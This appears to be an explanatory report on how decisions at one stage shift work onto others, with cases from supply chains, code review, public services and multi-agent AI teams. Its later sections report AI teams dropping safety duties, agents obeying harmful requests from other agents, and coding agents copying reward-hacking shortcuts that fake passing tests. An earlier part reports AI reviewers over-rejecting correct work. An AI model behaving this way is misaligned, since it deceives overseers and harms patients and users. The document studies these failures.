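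Each player had put $1 into a pot that went to the team with the lowest total cost, so they did not do this to improve a local score. Most also misread the cause of the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, the majority drew a large rise followed by a fall. A player who believes that customers caused the swings has little reason to change their own ordering, however they are scored.

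Lee and colleagues accept that players neglect goods on order but offer another explanation for part of the result. The players did not know the pattern of demand, so they could reasonably treat a rise in orders as a sign of future demand. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by telling every player the distribution of demand and removing the other operational causes. The bullwhip effect remained. Misjudgement can therefore produce it without any of Lee and colleagues' four causes, although their proof shows that a rational buyer can produce it too. Sharing sales and stock data helps a supplier who would otherwise have to infer demand from orders, but a player who forgets outstanding orders needs training or a rule that counts them automatically.

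### The beer game with AI agents

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the same game, with a separate agent in each position, and compared the results with those of student teams. Over 20 weeks, the 11 student teams averaged a cost of 3,207. GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142 and a small Qwen model 728, while the older GPT-4o mini averaged 7,093. Four teams with very high costs account for most of the student average, so it is a poor benchmark. The median student team's cost was 1,735, lower than GPT-5 mini's average.

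The agents also added their own variation to the orders. Long and colleagues ran one model 30 times with customer demand fixed at four cases a week. The orders still differed from run to run, modestly at the retailer and much more towards the factory. Choosing each order by majority vote over 10 or even 100 answers did not make the orders steadier, which suggests a poor ordering policy and not just random variation in the model's answers. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise attributes part of the bullwhip effect among AI players to short-sighted decisions.

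Stronger models can avoid the effect in calm conditions. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) told agents the distribution of demand and asked them to minimise the cost of the whole chain. At every position in the chain, all four models (two from the Claude 5.5 family and two from the GPT-6 family) placed orders that varied less than customer demand. Their chains still cost 4% to 77% more than one run by a simple ordering rule, mainly because two of the models held more stock.

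When the agents were warned that a typhoon might close the port supplying the importer, three of the four chains ordered about two to four times as many extra units as they would have under a rule that covers the expected shortage. The port did close after a second, more confident warning. In the chain run by Claude Sonnet 5.5, the wholesaler's extra orders then drained the importer, which could not restock, and the importer's backlog tripled from 64 to 191 unit-days (a unit-day is one unit owed for one day). When ordering, Sonnet's agents took into account at most 27% of the goods they already had on order, less than Sterman's average player, while the other three models took into account 47% to 90%. Every agent's goal was to limit the whole chain's cost, so misjudgement explains the excess orders better than a local incentive does. Joo and colleagues ran all four models at low reasoning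 effort and on only ten demand paths, so the ranking of models may not hold in further tests.

The simple ordering rule shows the transfer more cleanly. When every company in the chain stocked up under the same warnings, the retailer's backlog fell by 28 unit-days but the importer's rose by 39, a shift ratio of 1.4 on backlog alone. A retailer scored only on its backlog would still count that as a success. With storage and the other costs included, the chain's total cost was 78 units higher than if it had ignored the warnings.

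Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, scored each company on its own final cash and stock, and all three models amplified demand. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and at the supplier it was 13 to 179 times. These results can't show whether scoring each company separately makes agents do worse, because Amar used smaller models and different rules, and a textbook ordering rule also amplified demand in this game. Repeating a game with the same demand sometimes changed the amplification by a factor of 17. Much of the variation came from agents batching their orders, even though orders had no fixed cost. An agent that batches without saving money raises its supplier's costs but doesn't improve its own score, so this part of the effect is not burden shifting.

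Long and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They trained a separate copy of a model for each position on that position's costs alone, and the chain cost more to run than with the untrained model. Training one shared model on all four positions cut the cost by 40%. But the best version of the shared model also learned from each position's own costs, so the gain may have come from pooling experience across positions rather than from a reward that covered more than one position.

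### Cheap rejection

A checker can shift work onto the producer without ordering it to do anything. If the checker's score counts only the defects that slip through, rejecting doubtful work is always safer than accepting it, and the checker can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The producer then has to redo the rejected work.

Suppose the drafter from the running example uses its 4,000 tokens to write 20 documents, four of which contain one defect each. This time the checker returns the documents it rejects instead of repairing them. At a lenient setting, it misses 10% of the defective documents and rejects 10% of the sound ones. At a strict setting, it misses none but rejects 50% of the sound ones. If each missed defect harms the user as much as using 1,000 extra tokens, the strict setting prevents harm equivalent to 4 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 400 tokens. If the drafter spends 250 tokens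 on each sound document that comes back, the strict setting makes it use 16 × (0.5 − 0.1) × 250 = 1,600 more tokens. The shift ratio is 1,600 / 400 = 4, yet the checker's score improves.

Measured rates of false rejection vary greatly. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that language models often rejected correct programs, and did so more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. With that prompt, the models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs that the benchmarks labelled correct. Jin and Chen suspected that such prompts make models more inclined to find fault.

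Much of that figure did not hold up under further checking. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models, whose apparent false-alarm rate was 20.3% under the original scoring. The original verification code had never run the tests for one of the benchmarks. An audit of the labels lowered the rate to 16.0%. Further checks found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit, and correcting for these lowered the rate to 5.9%, so many of the apparent false alarms had been correct rejections. A producer who complains about an over-strict checker may likewise be wrong, so someone has to examine a sample of the rejected work before blaming the checker.

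Farrag's corrected rates give these expected results for 100 programs, 10 of which have bugs:

| Per 100 programs | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Buggy programs accepted | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Proposed fixes that pass the tests | none | 9.2 |

A builder who looked only at missed bugs would choose the fuller prompt, even though it misses only slightly fewer. It rejects about 99 more correct programs for each additional bug it catches, so on those two measures it is worth using only if a missed bug is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The working fixes in the third row change that result. If a working fix saves the programmer even a quarter of the work a false alarm creates, the fixes more than make up for the two extra rejections, and the fuller review would reduce the programmer's work overall.

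These programs were short, and other code may be harder to judge. Farrag cites a test of 12 current models on hardware designs. Individual models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, but 11 of the 12 accepted no more than 3.5% of the faulty ones. Nobody in these studies rewarded the models for catching defects regardless of how much correct work they rejected, so over-rejection occurs even without that incentive. A score that counted only caught defects would favour the models and prompts that already over-reject most.

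### Refused handoffs

A full stage can burden earlier stages by not taking new work. In Joo and colleagues' simulation, a closed port does this only because it lacks capacity. Four units arrive each day, so a three-day closure leaves 12 units waiting. Once the port reopens, it can handle five units a day while four keep arriving, so the queue takes 12 days to clear. This four-to-one ratio comes from real ports, where the median backlog across 488 storm disruptions took four times as long to clear as the disruption had lasted. The delay depends on spare capacity, and changing the port's score would shorten it only if that led someone to add capacity.

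AI agents' requests can be refused too, and it is easy to blame the wrong stage when that happens. In the first round of Amar's experiment, a model provider's limit on requests per minute blocked 8 of GPT-6 Luna's 288 decisions. The software recorded each blocked decision as an order of zero and a broken rule, as if the agent had chosen it. The errors disappeared when Amar slowed the requests down.

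In hospitals, the queue can stretch back through several stages. An emergency department can move a patient to a ward only when the ward has a free, staffed bed. Until then, the patient takes up space in the department. When the department is full, ambulance crews wait outside with their patients, and people who have called for an ambulance wait longer. The ward itself may be full because patients who are well enough to leave have no care home place or help at home.

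Local incentives can lengthen the same queue. Suppose a ward leaves a staffed bed empty for an hour, until the next shift, which saves its nurses 15 minutes of work. If a two-person ambulance crew has to wait for that hour, it loses 120 minutes of staff time, so the shift ratio is 8 before counting any harm to patients. An emergency department has a similar incentive to delay taking over patients if its waiting times start only at handover, because patients still in ambulances do not yet count.

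The ward's records of when a staffed bed became available and when the ward accepted the next patient help to separate the causes of delay. A wait before a staffed bed is available points to a lack of beds, staff or places to discharge people to. A wait after that may reflect an incentive, though poor communication or a slow porter can also cause it. Changing how the ward is scored can shorten the second wait but cannot add beds.

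## Measured cases in human organisations

To measure burden shifting in an organisation, researchers need data on both the people who make a decision and the people who bear the resulting burden. Few field studies have both. Open-source software is a good source of this data because its public records show who submitted each change and who reviewed it. Public services provide rarer evidence, from reforms that changed who paid for a decision but not who made it.

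### An early coding assistant

In an open-source project, almost anyone can propose a change to the code by submitting a pull request, which contains one or more saved edits called commits. A small group of trusted developers reviews it, asks for corrections and decides whether to accept it. A contributor who uses AI to write code faster saves time, but if the code is poor, the reviewers have to spend more time on it.

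In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect after GitHub released Copilot, an AI coding assistant, as a limited preview in June 2021. That version ran on a model derived from GPT-3 and suggested code as a programmer typed, whereas current agents carry out whole tasks.

The Copilot preview supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C++. Xu and colleagues studied 2,755 Microsoft-owned projects from a year before the release to a year after. They took the change in projects that mainly used a supported language and subtracted the change in the other projects. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally. The data did not show who used Copilot, and access went mainly to Microsoft and GitHub employees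 and some volunteers. The estimates therefore describe what happened when Copilot supported a project's main language, not what happened to people who used Copilot.

Projects in supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests. For a given number of pull requests, they had 2.4% more rework, meaning commits added after the first submission. The increase in rework seemed to grow, reaching about 10% in the tenth month, although the monthly estimates are noisy. Not all of this rework falls on someone else, since the person who submitted the code usually makes the corrections.

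Xu and colleagues then divided 1,699 contributors into quarters by how many commits each had made before the preview:

| Contributors, by earlier commits | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter (core developers) | −19.3% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

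The researchers conclude that Copilot helped peripheral contributors produce more code, and that core developers wrote less because they had more to review. But the increase in reviews seems too small to explain the whole drop in commits. A core developer had averaged 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. The researchers estimate that this changed by about 10 more reviews and 164 fewer commits, so each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits. Core developers also reviewed code in about 5% more projects, and moving between projects takes time, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

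Some of the pattern may be regression to the mean. People tend to do less after an unusually busy year and more after a quiet one, with or without Copilot. The comparison removes this drift only if it measures busy contributors in supported languages against busy contributors in unsupported ones. The published equations have no separate term for the change among busy contributors in the comparison group. If the drift remained, one would expect a steady slide like the one from +43.5% to −19.3%.

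Regression to the mean would not explain why core developers reviewed more, or why projects needed more rework. However, the evidence for extra reviewing is statistically weak, with a p-value of 0.086 against the usual threshold of 0.05, so the true change could be zero. The study is reasonable evidence that code needed more correction once Copilot was available, and weaker evidence that the extra work fell on experienced developers. It can't be used to calculate a shift ratio, because nobody has expressed the extra code and the reviewers' time in the same unit.

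### Coding agents and the review queue

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses later data on far more capable tools, drawn from the records of Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineers' work. It compares early adopters of AI tools with firms that had not yet adopted them. In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks that firms finished and put into use did not rise detectably, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%.

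A November revision has newer data from 655 firms, up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and finished tasks by 13.7%, though the rise in finished tasks is only borderline significant. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

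Those last two percentages look like a shift ratio of almost 2, but they have different bases. If coding took C hours before adoption and review took R, the ratio in hours is

0.434R / 0.227C ≈ 1.9 × R/C

The ratio of added review time to saved coding time is above 1 only if engineers had already spent more than about half as much time reviewing as coding. Suppose a firm had 100 hours of coding for every 25 hours of review. Agents would then save about 23 hours of coding and add about 11 of review, a ratio of roughly 0.5. The reviewers could fairly complain about the extra work, but the firm would still save about 12 hours overall, even before counting the extra finished tasks.

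Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. As with the drafter and checker, the effort required changed without any apparent effect on quality. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams were approving AI-written code with little scrutiny, but he withdrew the claim after reading the revision. He also notes that firms that pay for analytics are probably more disciplined than most and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages.

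Firms can't easily relieve the reviewers by assigning more people. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms had chosen reviewers at random. Automated reviewers haven't solved the problem so far either. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. The finding is only correlational, and the teams with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try AI review.

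Murphy-Hill's survey and 24 interviews help explain why review became harder. Pull requests had become larger and more numerous, and some authors took too little responsibility for what they submitted. Developers rated moving the work back to the author among the most useful remedies. In the running example, that means raising the drafter's budget from 1,000 tokens towards 4,000.

A reviewing stage can be slow even if no burden has shifted to it. *Writing vs shipping code* finds that human steps later in the process limit the gains from AI, and estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At that value, more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Reviewers could therefore hold up production even if each pull request were as easy to review as before. Chen and Stratton's data provide stronger evidence of burden shifting, because each review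 also took longer and more changes needed revision.

The burden also varies by tool. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents, along with a matched set from people, submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. GitHub Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews and the most demands for changes. Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. Yet the agents' code was less likely than human code to contain a warning sign of a security flaw (odds ratio 0.63), mainly because it contained fewer hard-coded passwords and similar secrets. Giving every AI submission extra scrutiny may therefore waste some effort. All five agents have changed a great deal since then, so the ranking is out of date.

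### Unchecked drafts

The same thing happens with emails and reports, which often have no official reviewer, so the recipient does the checking. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) analyses survey responses about working with colleagues who use AI. For 187 respondents (18.9%), AI had moved work to the recipient more than eliminated it. They had to verify claims, cut needless text or redo the task. Some had asked a colleague a question and got back an AI answer they could have generated themselves.

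One respondent objected to receiving documents labelled with a request to verify the AI's work: "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" The sender discloses the risk but still leaves the checking to the reader. A document sent to ten people may also be checked ten times, so the shift ratio can grow with the number of recipients. If checking would take the sender 20 minutes and each of ten readers 10 minutes, skipping it saves the sender 20 minutes and adds 100 minutes of work for the readers, a ratio of 5.

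The survey records what people chose to mention, so it doesn't measure how often colleagues send unchecked work or how much time recipients spend dealing with it. It also gives only the recipients' side. A sender might have saved an hour by passing on ten minutes of checking, which would be a sensible division of labour even if it annoyed the recipient.

Payment can make the problem worse. Xu and colleagues cite cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, which paid people who reported security flaws. The project ended those payments in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports used up reviewers' attention without identifying real problems. Each report gave its sender a chance at a reward for almost no effort, but the maintainers had to investigate it.

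### California's counties start paying

AI coding tools changed how much work people could send to a reviewer, but not who had to review it. A California reform changed little except who paid for holding young people in state facilities. *Misaligned incentives and the scale of incarceration in the United States* (Ouss, 2020) used the reform to test whether local officials sent fewer young people to these facilities once their own county had to pay.

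In most of the United States, county officials decide whether someone goes to prison, but the state pays for it. Probation and local programmes usually come out of the county's own budget, so the most expensive option can be the cheapest for the county. Until the reform, a California county paid $25 a month for each young person it sent to a state juvenile facility, about 1% of the full cost. A law adopted in August 1996 raised the fee, most steeply for the least serious offences:

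| Example of offence | Monthly fee before | Monthly fee after |
|---|---|---|
| Murder, armed robbery | $25 | $150 |
| Assault with a deadly weapon | $25 | $1,300 |
| Car theft | $25 | $1,950 |
| Misdemeanour, technical parole violation | $25 | $2,600 |

If a county could have supervised a young car thief locally for $500 a month, sending him to a state facility under the old fee would have saved the county $475 a month and cost the state $2,575 a month. The shift ratio would be 5.4 if the two options protected the public equally well. Under the new fee, the county would have paid $1,450 a month more for the state facility than for local supervision.

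Ouss fitted separate trends to monthly admissions before and after August 1996, then measured the drop between them at that date. Admissions fell by 38% to 63%, depending on the method. The new fees took effect only in January 1997, but they covered everyone then in custody, and the median sentence was 48 months, so counties had reason to react as soon as the law passed. The Journalist's Resource's *Youth incarceration fell when California required counties to pay more* reports that admissions averaged 94 a month over the six years before the law and about 57 over the four years after it.

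These figures cover only young people sent by adult criminal courts, who tended to have more serious cases. Juvenile courts sent more people to the state facilities, and those admissions also fell, though by a smaller percentage. Total yearly admissions fell by 1,543 between 1995 and 1997, and juvenile courts accounted for about 920 of that drop.

A method that relies on a single date can mistake another event for the effect of the law, so Ouss checked 19-year-olds entering adult prisons. They faced the same police and economy, but imprisoning them cost the counties no more than before. Their numbers did not jump. Ouss also checked whether counties had locked young people up somewhere else instead. In Orange and Santa Clara, the two counties with usable court records, the share sent to local facilities did not change significantly, while the share of cases that officials dismissed or diverted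 rose by about 3 percentage points, from 46%. State-wide, slightly more under-18s later entered adult prisons, which the state still paid for, but the increase was far too small to offset the fall.

In those two counties, the drop was clear for the less serious offences, whose fees rose most. For the most serious offences, Ouss found no statistically significant change, though there were fewer cases to study. This pattern is consistent with a response to price, but minor offences are also the easiest to handle in other ways, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

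Ouss suspects that probation officers made most of the adjustments, because they work for the county and recommend an outcome in each case. District attorneys had less reason to react. A lobbyist for the counties told The Journalist's Resource that sending someone to a state facility instead of a local one did not affect a district attorney's budget. So charging "the county" may have worked mainly because one group of county employees knew the new prices and could act on them. In an AI pipeline, a similar charge could fail to change behaviour if the builder's department were billed for checking but nobody considered the bill when choosing the drafter's prompt.

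Ouss found no evidence in juvenile arrests that the fall in admissions had led to more crime. The central estimate is 1,059 fewer arrests a month, from an average of about 26,000, but the margin of error allows an increase of roughly 7%. Arrests for serious property crimes fell by about 1,000 a month, and arrests for serious violent crimes did not change significantly. Arrests could understate crime if police had stopped arresting young people they expected the courts to release. But police would then probably also have released more of the young people they did arrest instead of referring them to probation, and Ouss found no change in how often they did this.

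The arrest results cover only the short run. Many of the young people admitted before the law were still serving long sentences, and others may have taken time to learn that the courts had become more lenient. Still, the state seems to have been paying for places that did little or nothing to make the public safer. Counties had used these places because they paid almost nothing for them.

### Hospitals and the care that follows

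Under Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, hospitals could similarly make decisions that someone else paid for. Medicare paid a hospital a largely fixed amount for a hip or knee replacement and paid separately for care after discharge. A hospital could therefore save money by moving a patient early to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, at Medicare's expense.

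In April 2016 Medicare began a programme that made hospitals financially responsible for the whole episode of care, from admission until 90 days after discharge. Medicare still paid each provider in the usual way, then compared total spending with a target price. Hospitals that spent less than the target and met quality standards could receive a bonus. From the second year, hospitals that exceeded the target could owe money. The programme was effectively an internal charge. Medicare assigned it by lottery among 196 metropolitan areas, so it provides stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

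Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues (2018) report the first-year results in *Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment Program for Lower Extremity Joint Replacement and Discharge to Institutional Postacute Care*. In the control areas, 33.7% of patients went from hospital to another institution, and the share was 2.9 percentage points lower in the areas with bundled payment. Medicare also spent $307 less per patient on institutional care after discharge in the bundled payment areas. Its total spending per patient was $453 lower than the $22,872 spent in the control areas, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Quality measures did not differ significantly.

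Barnett, Wilcock and colleagues (2019) followed the programme for longer in *Two-Year Evaluation of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement*. Spending per episode fell by 3.1% relative to the control areas, largely because fewer patients went to institutions, and complications did not rise. They also found no sign that hospitals had begun to avoid high-risk patients, which would have improved the hospitals' results by leaving expensive cases to others.

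Medicare saved less than these figures suggest, because it also paid the bonuses. Its accounts may leave out a further cost to families. A patient who goes home instead of to a nursing facility often needs help from relatives, whose time appears in no hospital's or insurer's budget. If a daughter takes two weeks off work to help, part of the apparent saving is a cost shifted to her. The trial showed that hospitals used less institutional care once they shared its cost, but it did not show how much the change cost families.

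The response was much smaller than in California, with about 9% fewer institutional discharges. This isn't surprising, because California's fee for minor offences rose from 1% of the cost to the full cost. Probation officers there could also often close a case, whereas a surgeon can't dismiss a patient who is unable to climb the stairs at home.

### A local target that saved lives

In all these cases, the deciding stage did better when it ignored the burden on other stages. But scoring one stage by itself does not always do harm, as England's four-hour target for emergency departments shows. The target required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and managers faced strong pressure to meet it.

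Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied the effects of the four-hour target for emergency departments in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*. Many more patients left the department just before the four-hour mark than a smooth distribution of waiting times would predict. The researchers estimated the distribution without the target and used the difference to measure how the target changed patients' treatment. The target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and treatment in the department and admitted more patients to wards, which raised costs. If only the wards' budget is considered, the extra admissions look like burden shifting.

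But deaths among the affected patients fell by 14%. The extra admissions, a side effect of the target, might have saved those lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye compared patients by severity of illness and hospitals by level of crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits were the more likely cause. They judged the lives saved to be well worth the extra spending. The evidence is less direct than a randomised trial because it relies on an estimate of a distribution that nobody observed.

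This target differed from the harmful ones mainly because it measured something of direct value to the patient. A seriously ill person benefits from quicker treatment, but the reader of a finished document doesn't benefit from the drafter using few tokens. A builder who counted only what later stages spend would have rejected the target, even though the value of the result rose by more than the wards' costs.

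Control over the later stage probably mattered too. The hospital that had to meet the target also ran the wards, so its managers could free beds or add staff when the emergency department needed them. An open-source contributor has no such control over a volunteer reviewer's time. However, the hospital did not control what happened outside its doors, and the mortality result is little evidence about people still waiting there in ambulances.

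The target was also a limit, so a department did not improve its score by discharging a patient after one hour instead of three, and it had little reason to rush the easy cases. The drafter's score could work the same way. If the builder rewarded the drafter for staying within 4 thousand tokens and gave no credit for using fewer, the drafter could use all 4 thousand, and the batch would use the minimum of 8 thousand. With a limit of 1 thousand, the batch would again use 17 thousand. A limit therefore helps only if whoever sets it knows roughly what the later stages need.

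## Safety duties that no stage is scored on

England's four-hour target set a numerical standard for something patients needed, but many duties have no such standard because they apply to the finished result and not to any one stage. Suppose the drafter and the checker write letters to hospital patients, and no letter may reveal another patient's name. The builder has told the drafter what to write and given the checker a list of spelling and factual errors to look for. Even if the checker fixes everything on its list and the batch costs as little as possible, a letter that reveals another patient's name can still go out without changing either stage's score.

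In a pipeline, the agent at each stage can assume that another agent is responsible for the problem, whereas a single agent writing the letters would have nobody else to leave it to. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility when it occurs among people.

### Single agents and teams

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to produce a business plan, and each task resembled a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. The consultants had roles such as cost analyst or web searcher and emailed each other. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job into tickets, and coding agents approved each other's work.

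Every result received a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. Language models graded the plans, using an ethics rubric based on Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. A low ethics score therefore means a plan departed from that document, not from ethics in general. For the programming tasks, the researchers ran the finished program on new data and measured what it did.

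One program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and which to discharge. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The business score depended on the average cost per patient, and the ethics score depended on the share of sepsis cases missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored 0.16 higher than single agents on business and 0.15 lower on ethics. Most of the programs with the lowest costs per patient came from teams, and those programs also missed the most sepsis cases.

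*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows why the program could not satisfy everyone. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. The agents were to catch at least 95% of the cases and spend an average of at most $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445. The budget covers treatment for only 14, so even a perfect program that stayed within it would miss half the cases. Someone has to notice that the two goals conflict and decide which one to relax.

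The gap was wider in the consultancy. On the original 7-point scale, single Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams. Single agents refused more requests, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points excluding refusals. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from its loans and noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minorities who paid late fees. A single agent declined to target them and suggested products that would improve customers' finances. A team proposed concentrating on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000. Some of its agents had raised ethical concerns, and the team responded by adding paperwork to help the bank defend itself against regulators.

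To check the model graders, Shen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the plans without knowing what had written them. They told the crowdworkers to judge what a plan would do if carried out, however cautiously it was worded. People gave the single agents' plans an average of 0.72 and the teams' plans 0.38, while the model graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. These ratings are better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size, because the two sets correlated only moderately (0.57) and only one person rated each plan, which leaves the level of agreement between people unknown.

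### The gap in other models

Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap in ethics. The two GPT models in the study generally did not, but this doesn't show that GPT models resist the effect. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 mini often failed to format its emails correctly, so its teams barely functioned.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the other programming task, a news recommender, it stayed at 0.14. Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation there than Opus 4.1, but the reduction was the same whether it worked alone or in a team.

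The improvement on sepsis did not carry over to later models. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. The share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was lower by 35 percentage points with Opus 4.6, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 59 with Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested. With Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about 1 point. But on the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A builder therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

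### How the duty gets lost

The transcripts in Shen and colleagues' study suggest two ways a team can lose a safety duty. In the first, the manager leaves the duty out when dividing the job. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. This resembles the information loss that Bu and colleagues measured in mathematics pipelines, except that a constraint is lost rather than a fact.

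The second failure is that an agent notices the problem but no one acts on it. Some consultants ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. Among the programmers, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

In one news recommender, an agent wrote documentation that said the system would minimise misinformation, while another agent wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. The code looks more like a misunderstanding than a decision to mislead readers, since the same ranking would be sensible for a list of articles to fact-check. But no agent was responsible for checking the code against the documentation.

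To test whether diffusion of responsibility explains the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the sepsis transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents, even though a team has nine chances to do each. If a single agent tested the complete program 90% of the time, a team would match it even if each member independently did so only 23% of the time, since 1 − 0.77⁹ ≈ 0.90.

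The researchers then estimated how much of each difference in sepsis cases caught would remain between runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing. The table gives averages over the five models:

| Set-up | Gain over the plain team (points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
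| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The 84% figure is probably too high. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. Trying to fix the program is also close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. On the news recommender, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

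### Reviewers and safety leads

Review did not reliably close the gap on either task. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety wasn't enough either.

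Naming one coder as safety lead worked better, though unevenly across models. The lead had to make sure the finished program was safe and could change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document alone barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably helped by making each coder more cautious. Knowing about the duty and being responsible for it therefore seem to help in different ways.

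Responsibility can also lapse when one agent delegates to another. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) finds that agents may carry out harmful requests from another agent that they would refuse from a user. It also finds that neither giving the subordinate stricter instructions nor reminding the delegator that it is accountable is enough on its own.

### Shortcuts that spread between coding agents

The agents in these teams were not rewarded for neglecting safety. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, began with agents that did have a bad incentive. They trained small open models on documents about weaknesses in a testing program, then rewarded them for code that passed its tests. The models learned shortcuts that passed the tests without solving the problem. The researchers then showed some of this code to other agents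 as examples of a teammate's successful work on different problems.

Many of the other agents copied the shortcut. After seeing ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 85% of submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. But when GPT-5.5 could try again after failing the tests, it used the shortcut in 25% of the problems it had failed at first. When the original models had received only the documents or only the reward, the shortcut spread to at most about 2% of submissions.

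Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing code. They derived a condition for the shortcut to spread. Suppose a small share s of the examples use it and each agent sees k of them. The agent then has a chance of about ks of seeing one shortcut. Let θ be the probability that it copies a single shortcut and u the probability that it solves a problem honestly. For every u honest solutions, the agent adds about ksθ shortcuts, so the share changes at each step by a factor of

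R = kθ/u

With five examples and θ = 0.1, an agent that solves 80% of problems honestly has an R of about 0.6, and the shortcut dies out. If the agent solves only 25% because the problems are harder, R is 2 and the shortcut's share initially doubles at each step. The experiments fit this pattern. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the shortcuts, but on hard problems one shortcut became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents. The agents also added comments justifying it, which grew more persuasive from one agent to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro used this shortcut 15% of the time when given ten examples from the original model, and 83% of the time when given ten from the sixth agent in a chain.

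An agent that earns its local score dishonestly can also be assigned more work. When an agent assigned problems to coders based on their past submissions and test results, it often favored the coder that used shortcuts over an honest version of the same model.

Code review helped more here than on the sepsis task, perhaps because a reviewer can recognise a shortcut in a single submission. When agents reviewed their own code, they all used fewer shortcuts, but most still used some. Separate reviewers blocked most shortcuts. Most reviewers did worse when they also saw a message that all tests had passed, a result the shortcut had faked. Reviewers that caught nearly every shortcut also rejected some genuine solutions.

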